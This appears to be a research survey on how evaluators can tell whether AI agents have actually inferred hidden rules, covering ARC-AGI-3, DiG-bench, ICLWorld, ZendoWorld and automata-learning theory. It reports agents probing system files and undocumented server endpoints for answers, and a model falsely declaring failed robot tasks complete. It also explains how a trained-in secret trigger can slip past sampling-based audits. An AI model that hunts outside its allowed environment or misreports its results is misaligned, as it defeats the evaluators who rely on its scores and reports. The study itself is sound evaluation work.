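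According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games before launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. An agent that matches this baseline on every level scores 100%, but a typical person would score less, because people fail some levels and take more actions than the baseline on others. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48%.

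Scores on the semi-private games rose quickly in 2026. In the results that Zeng and colleagues list, models released between February and April scored 0.1% to 0.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, reached 7.8% and 30.2%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

The same day, ARC Prize published a second score for Astra, 99.9% on the same games, using its Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long history so the model can keep using it. Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including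 TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses.

OpenAI had studied the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages when the history passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but its explanation makes sense, because an agent that learns in context cannot use what it has learned once the harness has deleted it.

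The Provider Adapter also makes it harder for an outsider to see what the agent has learned. In the standard harness, ARC Prize could read Astra's notes, which recorded objects, rules and plans in the model's own compact shorthand. Astra got its highest score with the Provider Adapter, where some of what it carried forward was a reasoning state that ARC Prize could not see.

In the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum reasoning effort beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more actions than people even on levels the systems solved. ARC Prize observes that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics. Opus 5's near-perfect score with the rule card fits this pattern.

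### Rule discovery in text

An agent may fail in ARC-AGI-3 because it misreads the grid. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by presenting each of its 70 games as a short string of text, usually a single line. Each action is one character, and both the rules and the goal are hidden. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another, knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them. Many games include a "creative mode", where the player can experiment without losing steps or lives. The benchmark counts games won and does not penalise exploration within the step limit.

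Opus 5 won 50 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, and the weakest model won one. Every game was won by at least one person on their first attempt, so the games are solvable, but this doesn't tell us how well a typical person would do. Most models played each game only once, so small differences in their number of wins are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

When Battleday and colleagues told Gemini the rules, it won 69 of the 70 games and almost stopped using creative mode. Unlike Ning and colleagues, they did not test a general text of the same length, but general advice is unlikely to explain a gain of 51 games. For Gemini too, the main difficulty seems to have been finding the rules.

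They also rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text. Gemini cleared every level, taking a median of 24 steps per level, compared with 23 for people. The same model scored 0.4% on the semi-private ARC games. Five games are a small sample, and the text versions could not reproduce the originals exactly. Even so, the result suggests that much of Gemini's trouble with ARC-AGI-3 came from the visual format or the harness, and that its score was a poor measure of how well it infers rules.

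In all these games, the agent chooses its own actions, so it may fail simply because it never collected enough evidence. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Hero's Journey*, a text adventure that gives the agent the evidence at the start. The agent reads accounts of earlier quests and then has to defeat a new guardian. In four of the eight tasks, the guardian's class and role determine which weapon works. In the other four, they determine which extra steps the agent must take and when.

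The rules take several forms. In one task, a guardian's class and role each contribute a number, and their sum gives the size of the weapon. If "ranger" contributes 2 and "berserker" contributes 1, the agent needs a weapon of size 3. In another, class alone determines the weapon, except that one role always requires the same special weapon.

Zheng and colleagues made sure the accounts contain enough information to recover the rule, a property they call *identifiability*. Suppose a ranger-prophet needs a large red weapon and a captain-chirurgeon needs a short purple one. The agent cannot tell from these two cases whether class or role determines the size. It needs cases in which class changes while role stays the same, or vice versa.

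The agent gets only as many attempts as it would take to try every option, and scores better if it succeeds sooner. People beat the strongest model by 13% on this measure, and by 30% when asked to state the rule. Only seven people took part, and the models included smaller ones such as GPT-5.4-mini, so these gaps may not hold for the most capable systems.

### Could the agent have searched?

An agent that can run code might score well without inferring the rule. To see how often this happened, Ning and colleagues rescored the Prime Agent runs. They first withdrew credit for levels on which one piece of code had submitted at least three failed paths, a program had kept playing in the background, or a script had finished the level before the model looked at it. Opus 5's score fell from 68.1 to 55.3. When they also withdrew credit wherever code had produced the winning moves, the score fell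 to 4.4.

The drop to 4.4 exaggerates how much Opus 5 depended on code. A run that loses credit for one level also loses credit for every later level, so one early use of code can remove most of a game's score. Opus 5 also scored 30.6 on the same games in the shared harness, where it could not run code. The rescoring shows that Opus 5 usually used programs to choose its moves when it could, but it doesn't show whether the model knew the rules.

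A search counts against the agent if it can succeed without knowledge of the rule, as when a program submits paths until the game accepts one. If the program instead looks for paths that satisfy a rule, someone must first write that rule into it, and the game may reject the paths it finds if the rule is wrong.

Zeng and colleagues built a harness, also called Schema, around the second kind of program. The model writes code that predicts what each action will do. The harness replays all the recorded actions and reports any wrong predictions so the model can correct the code. It then searches for a plan inside the program, which uses no game actions. While the agent carries out the plan, the harness stops it at the first wrong prediction. With Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, compared with 58.7% for Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

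A high score from such a search is good evidence that the agent holds the rule, because the rule is written in the program and has passed a test against the agent's experience. The rule may still be incomplete. In a version of Schema that did not stop at wrong predictions, one agent assumed that it could reuse a refuelling station, went back to an empty one and ran out of energy.

Search can also raise an agent's score without improving its knowledge of the rules. In one game, an agent without Schema's planning tools began a level with a program that had predicted all 252 recorded moves correctly. It still took 233 actions to finish the level, while the full version took 65. An evaluator who used action counts to measure rule knowledge would have underrated this agent.

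On DiG-bench, the number of lives lost helps to distinguish inference from trial and error. With GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, Schema won 19 of the 21 public games and lost 34 lives, while the basic harness won 11 and lost 96. An agent that just guessed more often would probably have lost more lives. But code does not always help. Battleday and colleagues found that Prime Agent more than doubled Opus 5's WITNESS score but did not improve its results on the two hardest tiers of DiG-bench.

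Some agents also tried to find the answer outside the game. In Prime Agent, models looked through local directories, searched system files for rules or source code, and sent requests to undocumented parts of the game server. Ning and colleagues found that none of these attempts revealed anything useful. If one had succeeded, the agent could have scored well without learning anything from play, and no one could have detected this from the score alone.

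### Could the agent have known the rule already?

Keeping test games private prevents a model from memorising them, but their rules may still resemble ones it has seen. The WITNESS pipeline compares each new rule only with its own archive, and Ning and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot guarantee that the rule is new to a model. A model is more likely to have seen the rules in their rule-card experiment, because it used public games, half of which combine documented rules from *The Witness*.

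The ARC-AGI-3 results raise a similar doubt. Opus 5 and Astra have the highest scores on the semi-private games, but they are also the only models in Zeng and colleagues' list whose training data extend beyond the benchmark's release. Those data could include the public games, or imitations of them, even if they exclude the semi-private ones. Fable 5, whose training data end in January 2026, scored only about 20% on the public ARC games but did better than both models on the early levels of WITNESS. We would expect this if familiarity with ARC-like games explained part of Opus 5 and Astra's higher ARC scores. But Opus 5 and Astra are also newer models, and the two benchmarks present the board differently.

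Comparing public and private scores can help detect memorisation. Battleday and colleagues found that Gemini won similar shares of the public and private games in DiG-bench. The games were new when Gemini played them, so the result mainly shows that the two sets are about equally difficult. That will make it easier to interpret the gap if a later model does much better on the public set. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize reports that one competition entrant found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden leaderboard. This is a reason for caution about Schema's 99.2%, which comes only from public games.

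Practice on similar games can also help a model with new rules. After training on the 22 WITNESS games, Qwen3.8-27B improved from 2.1 to 5.4 on the private games, with extended reasoning switched off. The gain is small in absolute terms, but it is an example of meta-learning because none of the private rules appeared in that training. Battleday and colleagues suspect that developers now train leading models on so many simulated environments that many short games resemble something in the training data.

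Familiarity with a type of rule matters less when the details change from run to run, as they do in Alchemy. But each game in WITNESS and DiG-bench has a fixed rule, so a model that already knows the rule only has to recognise it. *Hero's Journey* is closer to Alchemy's design because it generates 20 versions of each task, with randomly chosen names and different sets of examples.

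## Experiments that separate finding a rule from using it

When Ning and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a card stating a game's rules, it played almost perfectly. Without a card, an agent's score depends on both whether it found the rule and whether it acted on it, so neither success nor failure is enough to establish whether the agent found the rule.

Imagine an agent that prepares loan applications for a bank. One branch rejects every application that lacks a second proof of address, but nobody tells the agent this. After forty applications, the agent submits another without the second proof. It may not have worked out why earlier applications failed, or it may have worked out the rule and then attached the wrong file. If it does include the second proof, it may know the rule or may have copied the last application that went through.

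Researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart by passing one agent's experience to another, questioning a copy of the agent, changing the rule or the surroundings, or comparing the rule an agent states with its predictions.

### Handing the record to another agent

Mittal and colleagues, who devised the guessing game with the targets 137 and 793, wanted to know whether agents fail because they gather poor evidence or because they make poor use of it. In their test suite, LatentGym, an agent plays N games that share a hidden rule. For a hand-off, one agent plays games 1 to K, and a second agent inherits the complete record and plays the rest. If r_i is the reward in game i, the score that matters is the total after the switch:

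R_tail(A → B) = r_(K+1) + r_(K+2) + … + r_N

Here A explores, and B exploits what A has left behind. To compare A with B, the experimenter gives one role to a reference agent C, which is either A or B, and swaps the agent in the other role:

ExploreGain_C = R_tail(B → C) − R_tail(A → C)

ExploitGain_C = R_tail(C → B) − R_tail(C → A)

The exploration gain is how much more C earns when it inherits B's record instead of A's. The exploitation gain is how much more B earns than A when both inherit the same record.

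Here is an invented example with ten games and a switch after game four. The table gives the total reward in games five to ten.

| | A plays games 5–10 | B plays games 5–10 |
|---|---|---|
| A played games 1–4 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| B played games 1–4 | 3.6 | 5.1 |

With A as the reference, B's exploration gain is 3.6 − 3.0 = 0.6 and its exploitation gain is 4.2 − 3.0 = 1.2. With B as the reference, the gains are 5.1 − 4.2 = 0.9 and 5.1 − 3.6 = 1.5. B is better at both, especially at using evidence. The gains depend on the reference because, in this example, the better player also gains more from a better record.

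Mittal and colleagues used the hand-off to compare two versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, one trained on single games and the other on series of ten games with a shared rule. In the guessing game, using the series-trained model for exploitation (after the switch) raised the reward by 13% to 30%, while using it for exploration (the early games) raised it by only 1% to 17%. In Hangman, exploration made the bigger difference (20% to 62%, against 6% to 34% for exploitation). In a word-ladder game, neither swap changed the reward by more than 4%.

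"Exploration" has a narrow meaning in the guessing game because the player can't influence which targets come up. An agent that runs out of guesses is never told the answer, so exploring well largely means finding the target, which adds it to the record. The second agent may also benefit from seeing good play. When the original, untrained Qwen3-8B took over for the last two games, its reward was almost three times as high if the series-trained model had played the first eight. That record contained more of the targets but also eight examples of how to play, and the hand-off can't separate their effects.

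### Three ways to fail

Mittal and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They read the models' transcripts to explain poor scores, and they describe three kinds of failure.

In *adaptation neglect*, the model treats each game as new. In one series, the target was always 592, 781 or 926. Claude kept halving the full range from 1 to 1,000 and needed ten guesses to find 592 in game nine, even though it had already come up three times.

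In *adaptation breakdown*, the model looks for a pattern, or even finds one, but doesn't use it well. For example, Gemini ignored its own remark about low targets in a series where it had to search from 365 to 10,365 and every target lay between about 1,400 and 2,400. Before the tenth game, it wrote that the earlier numbers had run from 1,461 to 2,278, but it still opened at 5,365 and took 13 guesses. Searching a range of only 1,000 numbers takes about nine guesses on average, so ignoring the pattern added three or four guesses.

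Claude did something similar in a series of games with five coloured buttons, where the button most likely to pay out alternated between red and purple from one game to the next. At the start of game seven, it listed the earlier winners and concluded that red and purple seemed to "alternate or dominate". After 18 presses it chose yellow, but the correct answer was red. Yellow had paid out on three of its seven presses, which is weak evidence compared with the pattern across six earlier games.

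*Adaptation miscalibration* occurs when a model has the rule but applies it too readily. In some games, models scored lower with a full description of the rule than with a vague hint. For example, they settled on one button when the best button alternated, or proposed words that the word-ladder game did not allow.

Mittal and colleagues chose the three models to cover different developers and did only five runs per condition. The models were not the strongest of 2026, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The transcripts show that such failures happen, but they are poor evidence of how often a current leading model would fail this way.

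Training on series of guessing games taught a weak player, Qwen3-8B, to benefit from experience, but did not make it as good as a player that simply halves the range with each guess. Over ten games, the series-trained model earned a total reward of 5.78, compared with 3.36 for the model trained on single games and 2.23 for the untrained model. Its reward rose by 75% from the first game to the last, while the other two got slightly worse. It also kept its lead with a kind of hidden rule that it had not met in training. But each guess lowers the reward by only 0.02 from a possible 1, so a player that always halves the range would earn about 8 in total without learning anything from one game to the next. Whether the same training would help a model that already searches well is an open question.

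### Questioning a copy of the agent

Gemini happened to write down what it had noticed, but in *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked their agents directly. Each of the 160 tasks combines a goal with an unusual rule about how to reach it. The agent uses a computer in 110 tasks and controls a simulated two-armed robot in the other 50. It gets the rule either as text or as a video of a person following it. The video never states the rule, so the agent has to infer it.

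After the agent watches the video and before it acts, the experimenters add a multiple-choice question about the rule to a copy of its context.

Liu and colleagues compared answers with actions on 54 of the tasks, each with three different rules. On the computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions correctly but succeeded on 57.7% of the matching runs. On the robot tasks, it answered 50 of 51 questions correctly (98.0%) but succeeded on 10 of 51 runs (19.6%). A smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, answered every robot question correctly but succeeded on 5.9% of the runs. An evaluator who saw only the success rates would have badly underestimated what both models had learned.

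Much of the gap on the robot tasks seems to come from difficulty handling objects. The agent sees camera images and moves each arm by pressing buttons on a panel. In one run, Astra had to load four blocks into a box in a set colour order. It chose the right first block, but the block did not settle into place, and Astra gave up after repeatedly trying to grasp it again. Astra gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs instead of claiming to have finished, which suggests that it often detected its failures. Claude Opus 5.5 detected its failures less often, and declared the task done in 56% of its failed robot runs. Gemini's failure in the guessing game was different, because opening at 1,900 was no harder than opening at 5,365.

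A multiple-choice question can make an agent look more knowledgeable than it is, because the agent only has to recognise the right rule among the options, perhaps by ruling out the others. An evaluator could check for this by asking the same question to a copy that had not seen the demonstration. An open question reveals less about the answer, but the evaluator then has to decide how far to trust the agent's own account.

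### Changing the rule and the situation

An agent may also succeed because the rule matches what it would have done anyway. To detect this, Liu and colleagues wrote three alternative rules for each task, with the same goal and starting point. One task is to rewrite three customer notifications. The first rule makes the initial letter lower case and the rest capitals, the second reverses this, and the third puts every word in title case. An agent that formats text by habit can satisfy at most one of these rules.

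Astra solved 75.7% of the computer tasks under one set of rules and 48.6% under each of the other two, but only 37.8% under all three. Some of that drop is inevitable, since the share solved under all three cannot exceed the lowest of the separate shares. But a tester who used only the easiest set would have reported a success rate twice as high as the share of tasks Astra solved whichever rules it was given. Models did better with rules that agreed with common aims. For example, in the number puzzle 2048, they followed a rule to maximise the score far more often than a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner.

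Liu and colleagues also ran the tasks with the goal but no rule. Three models each solved between 2.7% and 8.1% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks. In all six successes, the agent made a plausible choice that happened to fit the rule. For example, all three models resolved conflicting records by keeping the newest value in each field, as the rule required. Such lucky choices are far too rare to explain Astra's results when it had the rule.

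A further comparison used the 13 computer tasks for which the video showed the whole task. The agents tried each task once in the exact situation shown and once in a new one, such as a music library with different songs. The four weaker models' success rate fell from 84.6% in the original situation to 46.2% in the new one. When the agents had the rule as text, the change of situation made almost no difference. The weaker models had evidently often repeated the actions in the video without learning the rule behind them. Astra and Opus 5.5 solved all 13 tasks in the original situation and 11 and 12 of them, respectively, in the new one. Thirteen tasks are few, but the average drop across all six models was 29.5 points, with a 95% interval from about 17 to 44, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

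The two strongest agents also coped with unfamiliar software. When the researchers moved 37 tasks to applications with a different layout and style, the agents' average success rate changed by no more than three points.

### Testing in a changed world

In ICLWorld, the agent sees a demonstration and knows its goal. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) removes both. In its framework, WorldTest, the agent explores a world with no goal or rewards and can reset it at any time. When the agent decides it is ready, it moves to a test in a modified version of that world. It knows the type of test in advance, but not the details.

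Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies this to 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and the strategy game Nim. Each world has three tests:

- *Prediction.* The agent sees a partly hidden sequence of events and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
- *Change detection.* One of the world's rules changes during the test, and the agent has to identify when.
- *Planning.* The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without being able to reset.

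The agent received no reward during exploration that could have taught it a winning routine, so it has to rely on what it has learned about how the world works. Using three tests also makes the results easier to interpret, because an agent that knows the rules but plans badly may fail at planning and still do well at prediction.

Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with five models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People scored higher in every world and on every type of test. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the researchers used the 80th percentile of their scores because online participants vary in how hard they try. The human figure therefore does not describe a typical person. On a problem marked right or wrong, people get full marks if about five of the twenty succeed, and with six options about three would succeed by guessing. Each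 model had only one attempt per problem, so the comparison favours people. All five models are now well behind the leading ones.

The exploration records are more informative. The human players reset every world at least once, and afterwards they often repeated nearly the same sequence of actions, as someone checking a hypothesis would. Claude did not reset the world at all in 31 of the 43 cases. Warrier and colleagues suspect that resetting helped people learn, but they did not test this, for example by removing the reset button.

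Some models also kept using rules that no longer applied. In the prediction tests, they sometimes recognised that their observations contradicted the rules they had learned, but still answered according to those rules. An evaluator who read only their reasoning might have concluded that they had adapted.

### Right predictions, wrong rule

Testing an agent's predictions doesn't require it to put the rule into words, but *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) shows that such tests can be misleading about what the agent knows. Its benchmark is based on Zendo, a game in which players discover a secret rule about arrangements of coloured blocks, wedges and pyramids.

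The player starts with two pictures, one of an arrangement that fits the rule and one of an arrangement that doesn't. It then designs its own arrangement and predicts whether it fits. If the prediction is right, the player may state a rule. If that rule is wrong, the player gets a counterexample, and play continues until the player states the correct rule or has seen 30 arrangements. Each game measures the share of correct predictions and whether the player found the rule.

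The main experiment used 22 rules, with five runs of each. Three agents used GPT-5 mini. The first only prompted the model, the second combined it with a search for programs that fit the examples, and the third kept a set of candidate rules and adjusted their weights with Bayesian updates. A fourth agent had access to the formal language used to write almost all the rules and had a vision system trained on these scenes.

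| Player | Games won | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows the rule language | 95.5% | 68.2% |
| People (6 of the 22 games) | 73.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 44.5% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 mini with program search | 18.2% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5 mini with weighted rules | 13.6% | 75.2% |

The agent with weighted rules made the most correct predictions but won the fewest games. People won far more games, although their predictions were hardly better than chance.

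An incomplete rule can produce many correct predictions. One of the rules in the benchmark is "at least three red objects and exactly one pyramid". A player that has found only the part about red objects will be right about every arrangement with fewer than three red objects. It will be wrong only about arrangements with enough red objects and the wrong number of pyramids, and it may never build one.

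The players also choose what to predict, and a player can score well by choosing arrangements whose answer it already knows. Such arrangements teach it little. If q is the player's probability that an arrangement fits the rule, the *expected information gain* from seeing the answer, meaning the expected drop in its uncertainty about the rule, is

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits.

This is one bit when q is 50% and only 0.29 bits when q is 95%. A player who always ran the most informative experiment would often be unable to predict the result. People may therefore predict poorly partly because they choose good experiments, though they could also be confused about the game.

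In a version of the game that replaced the pictures with written descriptions, the researchers estimated the information gain of each agent's experiments. After about ten examples, the experiments of the prompted agent and the agent with weighted rules yielded almost no information, less than randomly chosen arrangements did. An agent whose candidate rules are all wrong will design experiments to choose between them, and may learn less than it would by experimenting at random.

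With the written descriptions, the prompted agent won 57.6% of its games instead of 44.5%, and the agent with program search won 48.5% instead of 18.2%. Seeing the objects was clearly part of the difficulty, especially for the agent with program search, but all three agents still failed to find many of the rules.

The comparison with people is based on 19 participants, who played only six of the games. The prompted agent won 40% of those six, so the gap is somewhat wider than the table shows. GPT-5 mini is also a small model. When the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro instead, the prompted agent did about equally well. With Claude Opus 4.8, it won only 18.2% of its games, and only 29.1% of the predictions were correct. Random guessing would get about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so the low score may reflect a problem with the set-up as well as the model.

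An evaluator who asks about the rule only once, at the end, may also miss that the agent had nearly found it earlier. After seven guesses at the rule about red objects and pyramids, both a human player and the prompted agent had almost found it. Each then got a counterexample, overcorrected and moved further away.

### Choosing evidence when the rule changes

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents choose useful evidence when the rule may change without notice. Its tasks resemble office work more than games do. The agent sees cases from finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing, each described by several numbers, and picks one of four responses of increasing strength. A hidden rule determines the best response from only some of the numbers. Before each batch, the agent can *probe* by inventing cases and learning how well each response would do.

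The rule changes partway through. One of the relevant numbers stops mattering, another takes its place, and the effect of a third reverses. In the standard version, the harness deletes the completed cases and the agent's responses from the context, leaving only the scores. The agent therefore has to learn mainly from its own probes, but a sudden fall in its scores can alert it to the change.

Scores run from 0 for random choices to 100 for the best possible choices. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest score of the eight models, at 8.1. The researchers then changed one condition at a time.

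| Alteration | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Completed cases stay in the context | +9.4 |
| The rule never changes | +6.2 |
| The agent must probe before every batch | −2.0 |

More probing did not help the agents, but extra evidence they had not chosen themselves did. Wang and colleagues infer that the agents can learn from good evidence but choose poor probes. This is plausible and consistent with the uninformative experiments in ZendoWorld, but the researchers did not measure probe quality directly. The completed cases may also have helped because they resembled the cases still to come.

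They also asked each agent which numbers mattered and in which direction, just before the rule changed and again at the end, and kept the answers out of its later context. In 36.3% of the episodes they analysed for this, the agent gave the same account both times. The agents were better at noticing that a new number mattered than that a familiar one now worked the other way. The six models that had clearly learned something lost an average of 27 points when the rule changed, and none fully recovered. An agent's correct answer about a rule may therefore soon be out of date.

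### What each design requires

In all these experiments, the researchers controlled the tasks and could start fresh copies of the agent. An outside evaluator of a deployed agent may be unable to do either, and some of the experimental designs require more of this access than others.

| Design | Access | Does the evaluator need to know the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| New instance or changed world | Black-box | Yes, to build and score the test |
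| Stated rule against predictions | Black-box | Yes for the stated rule; predictions need only the outcomes |
| No-rule control | Black-box, with a fresh copy in the same harness | No, if success is otherwise clear |
| Several versions of the rule | Black-box for rules taught during the test; replay for rules learned earlier | Yes |
| Hand-off | Replay | No, only the scores |
| Branched question | Replay | Yes, to write and mark a multiple-choice question |

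Without replay access, the black-box designs also change the deployed agent, so the second test measures a slightly different agent than the first did.

The hand-off is unusual because its formulas contain only rewards. An evaluator could give the loan agent's record of forty applications to a second model and check whether that model gets more applications accepted with the record than without it. If so, the record contains something useful, even if nobody knows what. But the loan agent may not have found it, just as VMPO never inferred the chemistry that its own moves in Alchemy had revealed.

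The evaluator could find out what the loan agent knows by asking a copy of it a branched question. But she would have to suspect that the bank branch required a second proof of address before she could write a multiple-choice question about it.

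## What theory says can be recovered from behaviour alone

An evaluator who has never heard of the second proof of address might still hope to find the rule by testing copies of the loan agent often enough. Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1950s, in which the evaluator tests a sealed machine with a limited number of internal states.

### Finite machines

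Edward Moore set out the problem of studying a machine through its behaviour alone in *Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines* (1956). Each input makes the machine produce an output and may move it to another state. The experimenter chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, but can't look inside. Two states are *equivalent* if every possible sequence of inputs gives the same outputs from both.

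If two states are not equivalent, a fairly short test can tell them apart. We can see this by starting with all n states in one group and splitting it wherever a single input gives different outputs, then splitting further with sequences of two inputs, three, and so on. Once adding another input splits no group, longer tests won't either. There can be at most n − 1 splits, so a machine with 21 states never needs a test of more than 20 inputs, though the experimenter still has to find the right ones.

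*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) showed how to learn the whole machine using two kinds of query. In a *membership query*, the learner feeds in a sequence and observes the result, as in an ordinary test. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete description of the machine to a teacher, who either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a sequence for which the description is wrong. The learner treats two input histories as leading to the same state until a follow-up test separates them. Each counterexample reveals a distinction the learner had missed, and the learner eventually recovers a machine that behaves identically to the original on every sequence.

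Angluin's learner starts every test from the same state, which requires a way to reset the machine. Rivest and Schapire (1993), in *Inference of finite automata using homing sequences*, removed this requirement. A *homing sequence* is a series of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine has ended up in. Someone in a lift with no display in a four-storey building can press "down" three times and know they are on the ground floor. In other machines the final state varies, but the outputs identify it. After running the sequence, the experimenter can start the next test from a known state.

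Both methods still need the teacher to supply counterexamples, and nobody can do that for a deployed agent without already knowing what it has learned. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* shows that a random series of inputs can replace the teacher if the inputs take the machine through every state.

### Replay as a reset

The same idea applies to the loan agent, though it is far more complicated than a lift. The agent's weights are fixed, so the probabilities of its next output depend only on its context, which serves as the machine's state. With replay access, an evaluator can return to the same context before every test, which gives her the reset that Angluin's learner needs.

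The evaluator has to restore everything that could enter the context during the test, including the memory store and any files the agent's tools read. If the developer's servers hold part of the state, as they did with GPT-6 Astra's private reasoning in ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, she needs the developer's help.

Replayed runs also vary, so the evaluator needs many of them. If the agent attaches the second proof with probability p, her estimate of p from k runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/k), which is at most 5 percentage points for 100 runs. To reliably detect that a change to an application raises p from 50% to 60%, she would need about 400 runs of each version.

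Homing sequences are not much help without replay. Rivest and Schapire's method relies on returning the machine to earlier states, but each test of a running agent makes its context longer. Starting a fresh copy of the model provides a reset, but only to an empty context.

### A rule that a million tests can miss

Even with a perfect reset, the number of tests may be too large. Suppose a machine takes binary inputs and outputs 0, except after one particular sequence of 20 inputs, when it outputs 1. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 such sequences. A test of one sequence gives no information about the others, so in the worst case an evaluator has to try them all to establish whether such a rule exists. At one test per second, this would take 12 days. With 40 inputs it would take about 35,000 years.

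This machine needs only 21 states, so a rule can be simple to describe and still very hard to find. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives general techniques for proving lower bounds on the number of queries a learner needs. Angluin's 1987 learner could easily identify the 20-input machine, but only because the teacher would supply the secret sequence as a counterexample.

The search is also easy if the machine's output changes slightly after each correct input, because the evaluator can then find the sequence one input at a time, in about 20 tests. The worst case is a machine whose output doesn't change until all 20 inputs are right.

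Many real systems may be easier to learn than this. Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1996) studied machines whose states can be connected in any way but whose outputs are assigned at random. They found efficient ways to learn typical machines just by watching their responses to random inputs. The random outputs make the states easy to tell apart, whereas an observer would learn very little from a machine that outputs 0 almost everywhere.

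Learning in context also leaves evidence that a rule stored in the weights would not. If the loan agent has learned in context to treat one unusual combination of facts differently, something in that context must have caused this. An evaluator with access to the records can therefore start by varying the forty applications the agent has seen, instead of searching a million combinations. This shortcut is less useful if the agent has generalised in an unexpected way. It does not work at all for a secret that training put into the weights, and auditors in blind tests have missed such secrets.

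### What 300 clean trials establish

An evaluator can test a random sample instead of trying every case. Suppose the agent fails with probability p on each trial, and she sees no failures in 300 independent trials. The probability of this is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is 0.99%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

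"Queries and Concept Learning" (Angluin, 1988) compares equivalence queries with random sampling. A teacher answering equivalence queries would find any error in the evaluator's description of the agent, but a random sample can show only that errors are probably rare.

A rate below 1% may not be low enough, since an agent that handles 10,000 applications could still fail on nearly 100 of them. The bound also holds only for the distribution of cases the evaluator sampled from. For the 20-input machine, 300 random sequences have about a 1 in 3,500 chance of including the secret one. The evaluator would correctly conclude that the machine rarely outputs 1 on random inputs, but someone who knew the sequence could make it output 1 every time. Deployment can also accidentally trigger behaviour that the tests missed, for example if all 300 test applications came from employed customers and the agent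 behaves differently with self-employed ones.

Each trial should start from a copy of the same saved context, because a running agent could learn from the early trials, which would change its failure rate.

### Treating the agent as a Bayesian learner

An evaluator would need fewer tests if she already knew how the agent learns. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) describes a theoretical link between meta-learning and Bayesian statistics.

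Suppose researchers train a network to predict coin tosses. Half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and half from a coin that does so 10% of the time. Nobody tells the network which coin it is seeing. If the first toss is heads, Bayes' rule gives a 90% probability that the coin is the first kind, so the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. In the training sequences that start with heads, the next toss is heads 82% of the time, so 82% is also the prediction that minimises the network's average training error. Training therefore pushes the network towards the Bayesian answer, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

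In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared meta-trained agents with Bayes-optimal ones on prediction tasks and on bandits, in which an agent chooses between options with unknown payouts. The trained agents behaved much like the Bayes-optimal ones. Their internal computations were also similar, in that each kind of agent could approximately simulate the other.

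If the loan agent learned in this way, an evaluator could calculate from its record what it ought to have inferred. But she would also need its starting probabilities, which come from its training and can decide the answer, as in the guessing game. Nobody knows these probabilities for a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

Training can also leave an agent well short of the Bayesian ideal, as it did with VMPO in Alchemy. An evaluator should therefore check whether a model behaves like a Bayesian learner before relying on such a calculation.

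### The martingale test

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) presents a check that needs only a model's outputs. Suppose a model sees 50 coin tosses, 15 of them heads. A Bayesian learner that started with every bias equally likely would give heads a probability of 16/52, or 31%, on the next toss. If the model then generates the next 25 tosses itself before predicting again, it has received no new information about the coin, because it made up those tosses.

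In any single run, the imagined tosses may happen to include many heads and push the prediction up. But over many runs, the average prediction should still be 31%. This is the *martingale property*:

average of P(heads | real tosses, imagined tosses) = P(heads | real tosses)

When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's predictions stay the same on average as it conditions on data it has generated itself. If the average drifts, the model is treating its own outputs as new evidence.

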